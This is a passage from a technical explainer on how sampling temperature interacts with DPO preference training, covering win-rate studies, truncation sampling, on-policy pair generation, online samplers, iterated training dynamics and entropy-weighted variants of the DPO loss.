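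Human raters also judged PPO's summaries to be worse at the higher temperature, preferring those sampled at T = 1 to those sampled at T = 0 only 17% of the time. They preferred DPO's summaries at T = 0.25 to PPO's at T = 0 in 58% of judgments.

Rafailov and colleagues also applied the summarization models to news articles, which neither had seen in preference training.

| Model | Win rate at T = 0 | Win rate at T = 0.25 |
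|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 26% | 23% |

DPO lost five points from a small increase in temperature, so its robustness on Reddit posts did not fully carry over to news.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeated the summarization comparison at T = 1, 0.75 and 0.25 while testing their new method. DPO's results improved as T fell, as in the earlier paper, but PPO's got worse. They suggest PPO got worse because it was trained at T = 1. On a dialogue dataset, the methods ranked in the same order at all three temperatures, with DPO ahead of PPO.

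The two seemingly contradictory results for PPO can both be correct, because the experiments used different comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues compared each model with a fixed set of human summaries, while Xu and colleagues compared the models with each other, sampling both models in each comparison at the same temperature. In the second experiment, PPO's win rate could fall simply because the other models improved more.

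Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, tested a method that extends DPO from pairs to sets of preferred and rejected responses. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and measured the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 at different sampling temperatures. The win rate was highest at T = 0, at about 20.5%, and declined as T rose. The method beat DPO at every temperature tested.

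Low temperatures don't always help. In the *Relative Preference Optimization* experiment described earlier, the DPO model scored about the same at T = 0 and T = 0.7.

### Why greedy decoding often scores best

A win rate measures quality and does not include the KL penalty. In the example with a neutral reference, a perfectly trained policy at β = 0.5 chooses the better response 69% of the time. Greedy decoding would choose it every time, raising the average reward by 0.125 and the penalty by 0.309, but a benchmark would measure only the higher reward. A win rate that peaks at T = 0 is therefore not evidence that training went wrong.

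Lowering T also adds no information about what raters want. Tomihari and Sato show that sharpening a policy at the level of whole responses is equivalent to further reinforcement learning with the policy's own log-probability as the reward. For T = 0.5, this training uses the original policy as its reference and a KL penalty with weight 1.

Whether this self-reinforcement improves quality depends on the covariance between the true reward and the policy's log-probability. If the policy's more likely responses also tend to be better, sharpening raises the average reward. DPO training encourages this pattern by making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. When the reference model's preference for the worse response still outweighs the raters' preference for the better one, as in the right-hand column of the first table, sharpening makes the policy produce the worse response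 more often.

A different explanation is that DPO fits the policy poorly at T = 1. Unlike standard DPO, PPO trains the model on responses it samples during training, so the model gets feedback on its own mistakes. Suppose a DPO-trained model has a 0.5% chance at each step of sampling a token that spoils the text. A 200-token response then has a 63% chance of containing at least one such token. Lowering T makes these tokens much rarer, which can hide the poor fit.

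Experiments with PPO give this explanation mixed support. It fits Xu and colleagues' finding that DPO improved relative to PPO as T fell. But in the original DPO paper, high sampling temperatures hurt PPO's performance far more than DPO's, even though PPO, unlike DPO, had been trained on its own samples.

DPO's flat curve in that paper could also reflect overconfidence. If the top token has a probability of 99% and the only other token has 1%, T = 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 99.99% and T = 1.4 lowers it to 96%. For a 60–40 split, the same temperatures give 69% and 57%. A model with little randomness at T = 1 will seem robust to moderate changes in T, whether or not its confident choices are good.

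A better test of fit would measure the average reward minus the KL penalty at several temperatures. If training had reached the optimum, this quantity would peak at T = 1, because any other policy scores lower on the objective. A peak at a lower temperature would show that the trained policy was too spread out, and a peak at a higher temperature would show that it was too sharp. Win rates alone can't distinguish these three cases.

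Recent models are also often insensitive to T, however they were trained. *3DCodeBench* (2026), which asks models to write code for three-dimensional objects, tested three of Google's Gemini 3 models. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of text-to-3D programs that ran was 69.2% at T = 0, 68.4% at T = 0.7 and 69.3% at T = 1. All three models did worst at T = 2.

Greedy decoding can be a bad choice for models that reason at length, because they easily fall into loops or reach the length limit before answering. A little randomness can break a loop. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 61.7% of a set of mathematics problems with greedy decoding and 73.3% at T = 0.6. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figures were 12.7% and 31.5%.

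This problem varies in size between models. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), greedy and sampled accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math models after reinforcement learning, but by 12 to 18 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. The large gap for Qwen2.5-Math in *Beyond Sharpening* may have come from habits that training removes. In that paper, 25 steps of GRPO raised the model's greedy accuracy on another mathematics test from 9.4% to 63.4%, and a related method made many of its corrections by stopping the model from repeating the problem. These models weren't trained with DPO, but the results are a reason to check for repetition before using greedy decoding on a DPO-trained reasoning model.

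### Non-words at high temperatures

People usually raise T to get more variety. Slocum and colleagues tested this by asking a DPO-trained model for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member, collecting 100 stories per setting. At T = 1 the stories were well formed but repetitive, often using the same doctor's name and family relationship. At T = 1.4 the names and relationships varied more, but many stories contained strings that aren't words. In one, a doctor "felded" a sibling's hand, and the text soon broke down into fragments of computer code.

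A simplified vocabulary shows how a moderate increase in T can do so much damage. Suppose that one sensible token has a probability of 99.5%, and that 1,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.5% equally. At T = 1 the model draws a nonsensical token once in 200 tokens on average, and the sensible token is about 200,000 times as likely as any single nonsensical one. At T = 1.4 it is only about 6,000 times as likely, so the combined share of the 1,000 nonsensical tokens rises to 14%, or about one token in seven. Each nonsensical token drawn also becomes part of the context for later tokens, so the model can drift further from normal text.

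Incoherent text also makes diversity hard to measure. Slocum and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of 60 political statements and had GPT-4o mini judge how strongly each response agreed with the statement. The ratings varied more at T = 1.4 than at T = 1. But one published response at T = 1.4 calls a statement "partially valid" before becoming gibberish, and the judge rated it as strong agreement. Some of the apparent variety of opinion may therefore be noise in the ratings. On general chat prompts, the judge's scores for diversity of content eventually fell as T rose, because it often rated nonsensical responses as less diverse.

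### Truncation sampling

A common remedy is truncation sampling, which removes unlikely tokens before each draw and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's.

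The middle columns of the table give the chance of drawing a nonsensical token from the simplified vocabulary under each rule, with the temperature applied before the truncation. The last column gives the highest T that Slocum and colleagues used with each rule for a DPO-trained Mistral-7B model. They stopped there because responses at higher temperatures were nearly always incoherent.

| Sampling rule | T = 1 | T = 1.4 | T = 2 | Highest T used for Mistral-7B |
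|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 0.5% | 14% | 69% | 1.5 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0% | 4.6% | 66% | 1.7 |
| Top-k, k = 180 | 0.09% | 2.9% | 29% | 2.5 |
| Min-p, fraction = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4 |

Top-p works well at T = 1, where the sensible token alone exceeds the 90% cutoff. At T = 2, that token has only 31% of the probability, so top-p must include hundreds of nonsensical tokens to reach 90%. Top-k includes a fixed number of nonsensical tokens, but each becomes more likely as T rises. Min-p compares each token's probability with that of the most likely token, which removes all the nonsensical tokens in this example. A real vocabulary also contains mediocre tokens just above the min-p cutoff, so quality still eventually declines as T rises.

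Slocum and colleagues compared the sampling rules on 500 chat prompts, with 16 responses to each. They plotted each of three quality measures against each of three diversity measures, which gave nine comparisons. Truncation often improved the tradeoff between quality and diversity at high temperatures, but their training method beat every sampling rule in six of the nine comparisons.

Truncation can't restore variety that the model has lost. If DPO has reduced every alternative name for the doctor to less than a tenth of the probability of the most likely name, min-p with a fraction of 0.1 will remove them all at T = 1. Raising T first can bring some of them back above the cutoff, so combining the two settings works better for variety than min-p alone.

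### Extra randomness over many attempts

Higher temperatures can be useful when a model gets many attempts at a problem and its answers can be checked. Slocum and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per problem from a DPO-trained Mistral-7B model on two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH. They counted a problem as solved if any of the solutions was correct. The table gives results for the hard and medium GSM8K problems and the hard MATH problems.

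| Problems | Attempts | T = 1 | T = 1.1 | T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K, medium | 1 | 9.0% | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| GSM8K, medium | 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 63.9% |
| MATH, hard | 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0% | 30.6% | 21.3% |

On the hard GSM8K problems, T = 1.1 lowered the success rate of a single attempt but raised the share solved in 128 attempts by more than five points. This can happen because successes spread over more problems. If a problem's chance of success per attempt rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, its chance of being solved in 128 attempts rises from 23% to 40%. If another problem's chance per attempt falls from 20% to 10%, the model will still almost certainly solve it. Higher temperatures also reduce the number of attempts wasted on repeated solutions. At 128 samples, 30%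 to 40% of the final solutions repeated earlier ones.

The useful range was narrow. The model did worse at T = 1.2 than at T = 1 in every row of the table. Min-p sampling made high temperatures more stable here too. With min-p sampling, DPO gave the best results on the hard GSM8K problems, while Slocum and colleagues' method did better on the hard MATH problems.

A higher temperature also helped in a study of a much smaller model. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. They scored each continuation from 0 to 100 by how much its short character strings overlapped with those in the original. Averaged over 20 random seeds, the score was 41.29 at T = 0.5, 41.54 at T = 1, 41.86 at T = 1.5 and 41.78 at T = 2. They attribute the low score at T = 0.5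 to repetitive and conservative text. They also used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which they say kept out very unlikely tokens at T = 1.5.

However, this sweep used a checkpoint that had supervised fine-tuning but no DPO, so it can't show that DPO-trained models benefit from a high T. Feng and Yang kept T = 1.5 for their DPO experiments on sonnets. DPO improved the score by at most 0.28 points, compared with 0.57 from raising the supervised model's T from 0.5 to 1.5.

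## Generating preference pairs at temperatures other than 1

Sampling temperature also matters before training, when a model writes the responses for its own preference pairs. In a common recipe, the current model writes several responses to each prompt at some temperature T, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a pair. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) used five responses per prompt at T = 0.8 for the standard version of this recipe. DPO computes log-probabilities at T = 1, so responses sampled at any other temperature come from a different distribution than the one the loss uses.

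Researchers call preference pairs on-policy when the responses come from the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from people or other models. By a stricter definition, only responses sampled at T = 1 are on-policy.

### The gap between the samples and the policy

Let p(yₜ) be the probability of a response's t-th token at T = 1, and q(yₜ) its probability at the temperature used for sampling. The response's probability under the policy, divided by its probability under the sampler, is

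w(y) = Πₜ p(yₜ) / q(yₜ), where q(yₜ) = p(yₜ)^(1/T) / Σᵥ p(v)^(1/T)

The product runs over the response's tokens and the sum over the vocabulary. Suppose every token is a choice between one option with a probability of 90% and another with 10%. At T = 0.7, the second option's probability falls to 4.2%, so a response of 100 tokens contains about four unlikely tokens on average, compared with ten at T = 1. A response with ten unlikely tokens has w ≈ 23, so the policy is 23 times as likely to write it as the sampler is.

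This gap can be serious when a model is trained to imitate its own samples. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on those models' own correct and concise answers, using the ordinary supervised loss rather than DPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably on samples generated at T = 1. At T = 0.3 and 0.6, its answers became too short and its accuracy fell, while at T = 1.2 and 1.5, the loss kept rising. Zhao and colleagues attribute both failures to off-policy samples.

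Such a mismatch grows when a model repeatedly imitates its own samples. If a model learned to match its samples at T = 0.6 exactly, a token's probability would rise from 90% to 97.5% after one round and 99.8% after two. At T = 1.2, it would fall from 90% to 86% and then 82%. However, the stable runs used top-p sampling with p = 0.95, which also departs from the policy, so some mismatch is tolerable.

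DPO's loss measures how well the policy predicts a pair's label, and the correct prediction doesn't depend on how often the pair is sampled. DPO therefore doesn't need to weight responses by w, as a method that imitates its samples would.

Hugging Face's DPO trainer, unlike its GRPO trainer, therefore doesn't need the sampling temperature T. Dividing by T in the DPO loss would train a different policy rather than correct the data.

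### When the optimum depends on the pairs

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that if labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimal policy minimizes the DPO loss whichever distribution the pairs come from. As with IPO, other policies can reach the same minimum if some responses never appear in a pair. In principle, sampling at any T above zero can produce every response, since the softmax gives every token some probability, but greedy decoding and top-p sampling exclude some responses.

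When the number of pairs is limited, T affects how much we can learn about each response. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the policy gives them probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The table shows what 10,000 pairs of independent samples would contain on average.

| T | Share of C among samples | Pairs with two different answers | Pairs comparing C with another answer |
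|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 1,708 | 364 |
| 1 | 10% | 4,600 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 19.8% | 6,094 | 3,171 |

At T = 0.5, five pairs in six contain the same answer twice and give DPO no training signal. C appears in only a fifth as many useful pairs as at T = 1, so its estimated reward is roughly twice as uncertain. Training also corrects errors about C more slowly. Kim and colleagues show that in one gradient step, a response's implicit reward changes in proportion to how often the response appears, times the gap between its true win rate and the one the policy predicts. This formula ignores how updates on one response affect others. With a real vocabulary, many of the extra samples at T = 2 would be nonsense, so its apparent advantage would shrink.

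Real preferences seldom follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove that unless they do, the DPO optimum depends on the sampling distribution, even among distributions that cover every response. DPO then finds the Bradley-Terry model that best fits the sampled pairs, and different samples give different fits.

For example, suppose raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. No set of rewards reproduces all three figures. Suppose also that the current policy, which is also the reference, gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%. Even with unlimited labeled pairs, the DPO optimum at β = 0.1 depends on the sampling temperature. At T = 1, most informative comparisons are between A and B, and the optimum makes A 3.4 times as likely as B. At T = 2, C makes up 14% of the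 samples, so B's wins over C count for more, and the optimum makes B 1.5 times as likely as A.

The best-and-worst recipe also departs from the theory in how it assigns labels. If the higher-scoring response is always the chosen one, a given pair always gets the same label, so no finite margin minimizes the DPO loss at any T.

### Hard pairs and identical pairs

A lower T can make each pair more useful, even though it produces fewer distinct ones. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, compare a language model to the part of a search engine that retrieves documents. Such retrievers learn most from "hard negatives", wrong documents that are difficult to tell from right ones. To test whether the same holds for language models, they trained Mathstral-7B on the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, always using a correct solution as the chosen response.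 They tried four kinds of rejected response:

- a response to an unrelated prompt
- a response to a different mathematics problem
- a wrong solution to the same problem, sampled at T = 1
- a wrong solution to the same problem, sampled at T = 0.7

The trained model improved with each step down this list. A wrong solution sampled at a low T tends to contain tokens to which the model gives high probability, so training on it corrects a mistake the model would often make. The result also fits Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of unlikely responses mostly raises the probability of the model's most likely ones.

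Jin and colleagues then ran three rounds of DPO on general chat prompts, generating new pairs at various temperatures. Lowering T helped until it reached about 1 for Mistral-7B and 0.9 for Gemma-2-2B. Below those temperatures, the responses to a prompt became too similar to rank, and the trained models got worse.

These thresholds depend on more than the model. In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues used losses that compare several responses at once. They searched temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2 and chose 0.8 for the same Mistral model. They drew ten responses per prompt, which may explain why a lower temperature still gave enough variety.

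Wang and colleagues measured the same tradeoff on Gemma-2-9B. In their method, a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, generates the first few tokens of each response and Gemma generates the rest. In one example, Gemma refused to describe a specific event when generating the whole response, but gave a detailed account after the opening "A few years ago". The temperature test used four Qwen tokens per response, so its pairs are not purely on-policy. The reward gap in the table is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, not the DPO margin Δ.

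| T | Average reward | Reward gap | Consistency with policy | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1498 | 0.0148 | 0.91 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.1498 | 0.0153 | 0.90 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.1498 | 0.0157 | 0.88 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.1497 | 0.0162 | 0.86 | 70.6% |

Average reward barely changed, while the reward gap grew by 9% from the lowest T to the highest. Wang and colleagues conclude that a low T makes the two responses too similar and a high T makes them too inconsistent with the policy. The win rates are weak evidence for an optimum at 0.7 because they span only 1.8 points, and each has a standard error of about 1.6 points with 805 test prompts.

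The consistency measure doesn't show how closely the samples match the policy at T = 1 either. It divides each token's probability by the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, which is the average probability of a token drawn at T = 1. It then takes the geometric mean of these ratios over the response. For a token distribution of 60%, 30% and 10%, the measure is 0.89 at T = 1, 1.10 at T = 0.5 and 1.30 for greedy decoding. Because it rises as T falls, a high value shows that the response is typical of the model but doesn't show that the sampling distribution is the right one. If a mismatch with the policy at T = 1 were the problem, T = 0.8 should have been better than T = 0.5 because it is closer to 1.

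Which model wrote the responses mattered more than T. Gemma's win rate after DPO was 68.4% with its own responses, 65.8% with those from Qwen2.5-72B and 57.2% with those from Athene-70B. But a Mistral model with little previous post-training did better with Qwen's off-policy responses than with its own. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the higher quality of Qwen's responses, which matters more when the model is less sensitive to a shift in distribution.

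### Samplers that speed up training

In online DPO, the model generates new pairs as training proceeds, so the sampler can change with the policy. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study how quickly the implicit rewards approach the true ones in this setting. They assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, rewards lie between 0 and 1, each response has its own adjustable score, and gradients are exact.

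If both responses come from a uniform distribution, the largest error in any reward difference is at most 0.588^k after k updates. With the mixed sampler, it is at most 0.611^(2^k − 1). After five updates, these bounds are about 0.07 for uniform sampling and 0.0000002 for the mixed sampler.

The mixed sampler works by correcting for the shape of the logistic curve. When two implicit rewards differ by z, the slope of the curve is

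σ′(z) = 1 / (2 + e^z + e^(−z))

The sigmoid's slope is smaller for pairs with a large difference z in implicit reward, so an error in their rewards produces a weaker training signal. Sampling each pair in proportion to 2 + e^z + e^(−z) cancels this effect. Uniformly sampled pairs contribute the 2. The exponential terms come from pairs in which one response is drawn in proportion to the exponential of its implicit reward and the other in proportion to the exponential of its negative implicit reward.

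Uniform sampling isn't practical for a language model, because almost every string of tokens is nonsense. Shi and colleagues prove that a policy's shortfall on the training objective is at most its average error over pairs with one response from the optimal policy and one from the current policy. Accuracy therefore matters most on the responses these policies generate, which is a reason not to collect pairs at a very high T.

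For some pairs, their practical sampler draws both responses from the current policy at T = 1. For the rest, it samples the first response using token scores equal to 1.5 times the policy's scores minus 0.5 times the reference's, and the second using the average of the two models' scores. If the reference were uniform, this would amount to sampling the first response from the policy at T = 0.67 and the second at T = 2.

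The table gives win rates against the reference model on test prompts after three rounds of training.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF dataset | Iterative-Prompt dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement came simply from using the current policy. On Iterative-Prompt, the mixed sampler added another 0.9 points, less than its standard deviation of 1.7 points over three seeds. The same reward model labeled the pairs and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the responses. Shi and colleagues also avoided unanimous labels by including both orders of each pair in the loss, weighted by the reward model's implied probabilities.

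### Repeated rounds

Generating each round's pairs from the latest policy creates a feedback loop. Chen and colleagues analyze this loop mainly for IPO, whose optimum has a simple formula:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(p(y) / β)

Here p(y) is the probability that raters prefer y to a response from the sampler. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) Unlike DPO's optimum, this one depends on the sampler even when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to a poor response C 95% of the time, and B to C 93% of the time. Comparisons with C hardly separate A from B. At β = 0.1, IPO multiplies the reference odds of A over B by about 1.8 if half the samples are C, and by 2.6 if only 5% are. A lower T that produces fewer poor responses would therefore raise the IPO policy's odds of A over B.

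Chen and colleagues prove a weaker result for DPO. When preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model and the learned rewards are far apart, a small shift towards uniform sampling reduces a weighted average of the differences between the rewards.

Over many rounds, the policy may never settle. Suppose that raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 1/2 + a. Let u be the share of samples that come from the current policy, with the rest coming from a fixed uniform distribution. Let h measure how closely the reference follows the current policy, from 0 for a fixed uniform reference to 1 for one that the developer replaces every round. The policy then keeps cycling around an even split if

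h² + c × a²u² / (3β²) > 1

where c is 1 for IPO and 16 for DPO. With a fixed reference, fully on-policy sampling and 60–40 preferences, IPO cycles when β is below about 0.06, and DPO when it is below about 0.23. The usual β of 0.1 would therefore be stable for IPO but not for DPO. Replacing the reference every round makes both unstable at any β.

Chen and colleagues don't vary T, but their condition for cycling can be extended to other temperatures when answers are one token long. When the policy is near an even split, sampling at temperature T multiplies any imbalance by 1/T, which has the same effect as replacing u with u/T. At T = 0.5, DPO would cycle at any β below about 0.46. Raising T or mixing in samples from a fixed source would make cycling less likely.

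When raters agree on a clear ranking, the policy can collapse onto a single response. Chen and colleagues prove that IPO's entropy falls to zero if each round's policy becomes the next round's reference. With a partly fixed reference, the policy doesn't fully collapse, but it can still become very concentrated. For DPO, if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and every round reaches its optimum, each round multiplies the policy by exp(r/β), so k rounds at β have the same result as one round at β/k. Three rounds at β = 0.3 would make the policy as sharp as one round at β = 0.1, whatever T the developer used to collect the pairs.

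Chen and colleagues tested the IPO dynamics in simulations with sets of four responses from HelpSteer, without training a language model. Stronger feedback produced larger oscillations in the 118 sets with cyclic preferences and lower entropy in the 4,924 sets with a consistent ranking. The simulations probably overstate how common cycles are, because each comparison used a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness or correctness. This can create a cycle even when raters rank the responses consistently on every quality.

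## Training the policy with its own temperature

A developer can make a model sharper or more varied by changing β and retraining, but this also changes how much the reference policy counts relative to the raters. The developer can also change the sampling temperature T after training, but the resulting policy isn't optimal for DPO's training objective. Two proposed methods, H-DPO (Omura and colleagues) and Soft Preference Learning (Slocum and colleagues), instead train the policy at a sequence-level temperature s.

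### Splitting the KL penalty

The KL divergence is the difference between two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y) over the policy's responses. The cross-entropy is low when the policy's responses are also likely under the reference. In the "The sky is" example, with the T = 0.5 row as the policy and the T = 1 row as the reference, the cross-entropy is 0.56 and the entropy is 0.44, so the divergence is 0.12.

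Ordinary RLHF and DPO multiply both quantities by β. The new methods keep β on the cross-entropy but give the entropy a weight of sβ, so the objective becomes

average reward + sβ × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

With s = 1 this is the usual objective. By the same reasoning as for ordinary DPO, at the optimum the quantity

r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − sβ log π(y)

must have the same value for every response. Solving for the policy gives

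π_s(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1/s) × exp(r(y) / (sβ)) = [ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) ]^(1/s)

The expression in square brackets is DPO's optimal policy before normalization. The new optimum is therefore DPO's optimum at sequence-level temperature s.

The matching loss follows in the same way as DPO's. Solving the formula for the reward and subtracting the rewards of the two responses removes the normalizing constant, which leaves

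L = −log σ( sβ × log(π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x)) − β × log(π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

This change affects one line of the DPO code that Rafailov and colleagues published. That code already computes the policy's log-ratio and the reference's log-ratio separately, and the new loss multiplies the policy's by s.

In the earlier example of the DPO loss, the policy's log-ratio is 3 and the reference's is 1. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.598 for s = 1, 0.572 for s = 1.2 and 0.626 for s = 0.8. For the loss to be 0.598, the policy's log-ratio would have to be 2.5 at s = 1.2 and 3.75 at s = 0.8. With a smaller s, the policy must therefore separate the two responses more strongly to reach the same loss.

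Other researchers have since used losses of the same form. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, apply one to programming agents. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, derive one by maximizing entropy subject to limits on reward and on the KL divergence. Their symbols differ:

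| Paper | Weight on the policy's log-ratio | Weight on the reference's log-ratio | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omura and colleagues | αβ | β | α |
| Slocum and colleagues | α | β | α/β |
| Yu and colleagues | ζ | γ | ζ/γ |
| Pan and colleagues | (1 + λ₂)/λ₁ | λ₂/λ₁ | (1 + λ₂)/λ₂ |

The symbol α has different meanings in H-DPO and Soft Preference Learning. At β = 0.1, α = 0.9 gives s = 0.9 in H-DPO but s = 9 in Soft Preference Learning.

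### What s can change that β can't

For two responses, the new optimum satisfies

policy log-odds = (1/s) × reference log-odds + (1/(sβ)) × rater log-odds

Ordinary DPO always gives the reference a weight of 1. With two coefficients, a developer can choose both that weight and the weight on the raters' preferences. Slocum and colleagues point out that setting sβ = 1 reproduces the raters' proportions, apart from the influence of the reference. In the earlier example, 80% of raters prefer y₁, but the reference is 10 times as likely to produce y₂ as y₁. A policy trained with ordinary DPO at β = 1 chooses y₁ 29% of the time. Setting β = 0.1 and s = 10 keeps the raters' weight the same but reduces the reference's to a tenth, so the policy chooses y₁ 76% of the time.

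Restoring minority views requires a large s. The table shows the majority response's share under the optimal policy at β = 0.1 with a neutral reference.

| s | 60% of raters prefer it | 80% of raters prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% | 99.9999% |
| 1.1 | 97.6% | 99.9997% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% |

Raising s keeps the ranking of complete responses but improves the odds of the less likely response, often the longer one. In the earlier example of a response with 20 extra tokens, the reference model's odds against it are about a million to one. If raters like both responses equally, s = 1.2 reduces these odds to about 100,000 to one.

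Length also affects the start of training. Ordinary DPO begins with a loss of 0.693 on every pair. With s = 1.1 and β = 0.1, a pair whose chosen response has a log-probability 100 lower than the rejected one, perhaps because it is much longer, begins with a loss of 1.31. The first updates therefore give such pairs more weight. Developers who raise s should check whether responses get longer before attributing a change in benchmark scores to variety.

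Changing s doesn't give the loss a minimum for pairs with only one label. But if training stops at the same loss as ordinary DPO, the policy's log-odds are 1/s times as large, so a larger s still makes the policy flatter.

### Matching s to the sampling temperature

Developers often know roughly what sampling temperature people will use. They can choose s to suit that temperature in two ways, which move s in opposite directions.

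If the developer wants the sharpness of a low temperature T, the natural choice is to train with s = T and sample at temperature 1. Training with s = 0.7, for example, makes the optimal policy equal to DPO's optimum at a sequence-level temperature of 0.7. This is the reasoning behind H-DPO. Omura and colleagues argue that the sharper policy is then optimal for a stated objective, which isn't true of a DPO model that a user sharpens later.

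If the developer instead wants the deployed model to match DPO's optimum and expects users to sample at T, the right choice is s = 1/T. Training raises DPO's optimum to the power 1/s = T, and sampling raises the result to the power 1/T, so the two cancel. For T = 0.7, training with s ≈ 1.43 makes the policy flatter than DPO's optimum, and sampling sharpens it back.

Training and evaluation temperatures often differ outside DPO too. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, trains its models at a temperature of 1 and evaluates them at 0.7. Whether such a gap needs correcting depends on why the evaluation temperature is low. If the developer chose 0.7 because it gives better answers, setting s = 1/T would undo the benefit.

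Compensating with s = 1/T is exact only if the sampler applies T to whole responses, but ordinary samplers apply it token by token. In the earlier example of ten stories and one refusal, DPO's optimum refuses 40% of the time, and ordinary sampling at T = 0.5 lowers this to 31%. Training with s = 2 gives a policy that refuses 21% of the time at T = 1. Ordinary sampling at T = 0.5 then lowers this to 6%, which is much further from the optimum's 40% than the 31% obtained without compensation.

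Building in sharpness with s = 0.5 has a related problem, since the same model would refuse 82% of the time when sampled at T = 1. A developer who liked how a DPO model behaved at T = 0.5 would get a very different model by training with s = 0.5. Both choices of s are exact for one-token answers.

### Putting the sampling temperature inside the loss

A loss can account for token-by-token sampling directly. Write π_T(y|x) for the probability that a sampler at temperature T produces response y. Using these probabilities for both models in the DPO loss gives

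L = −log σ( β × [ log(π_T(y_w|x) / π_ref,T(y_w|x)) − log(π_T(y_l|x) / π_ref,T(y_l|x)) ] )

where π_ref,T is the reference sampled at the same T. DPO's derivation works for any distribution over responses, so the optimal sampled policy is π_ref,T × exp(r/β), up to a normalizing constant. The model is then optimal as people actually sample it, but relative to a sharpened or flattened reference. A variant scales only the policy's scores and keeps the reference at T = 1. Its optimum makes the sampled policy equal to DPO's usual optimum, which is what s = 1/T can't guarantee for long responses.

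When each answer is a single token, these losses reduce to simpler ones. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the normalizing sums cancel and the policy's log-ratio is their score difference divided by T. Scaling both the policy and the reference model therefore gives ordinary DPO with β/T in place of β, while scaling only the policy gives the separate-coefficient loss with s = 1/T.

The table uses the earlier case, in which 60% of raters prefer y₁, the reference model gives y₂ four times the probability of y₁, β = 0.5, and users sample at T = 0.5.

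| Training loss | Share of y₁ when sampled at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 24% |
| Both models' scores divided by 0.5 | 12% |
| Only the policy's scores divided by 0.5 | 36% |

DPO's optimum at T = 1 also has a 36% share, so scaling only the policy reaches the target. Scaling both models ends up further from the target than scaling neither, because it sharpens the reference but not the raters' preference. For longer responses, the two answers soon have different contexts, so the normalizing sums no longer cancel and neither loss reduces to a change of coefficient.

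Scaling both models has the practical advantage that training still starts from a margin of zero on every pair. With either version, dividing scores by a T below 1 makes the early updates larger, so a fair test would need to adjust the learning rate.

No published study appears to have trained a language model with either version at a fixed T. Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization*, where they trained a small added layer to choose the sampling temperature. They generated several responses at temperatures the layer had picked, paired the best with the worst, and trained the layer with a version of the DPO loss. One of the losses they tried averages each token's probability over all the available temperatures, weighted by how likely the layer is to pick each temperature. It does this for both the policy and the reference.

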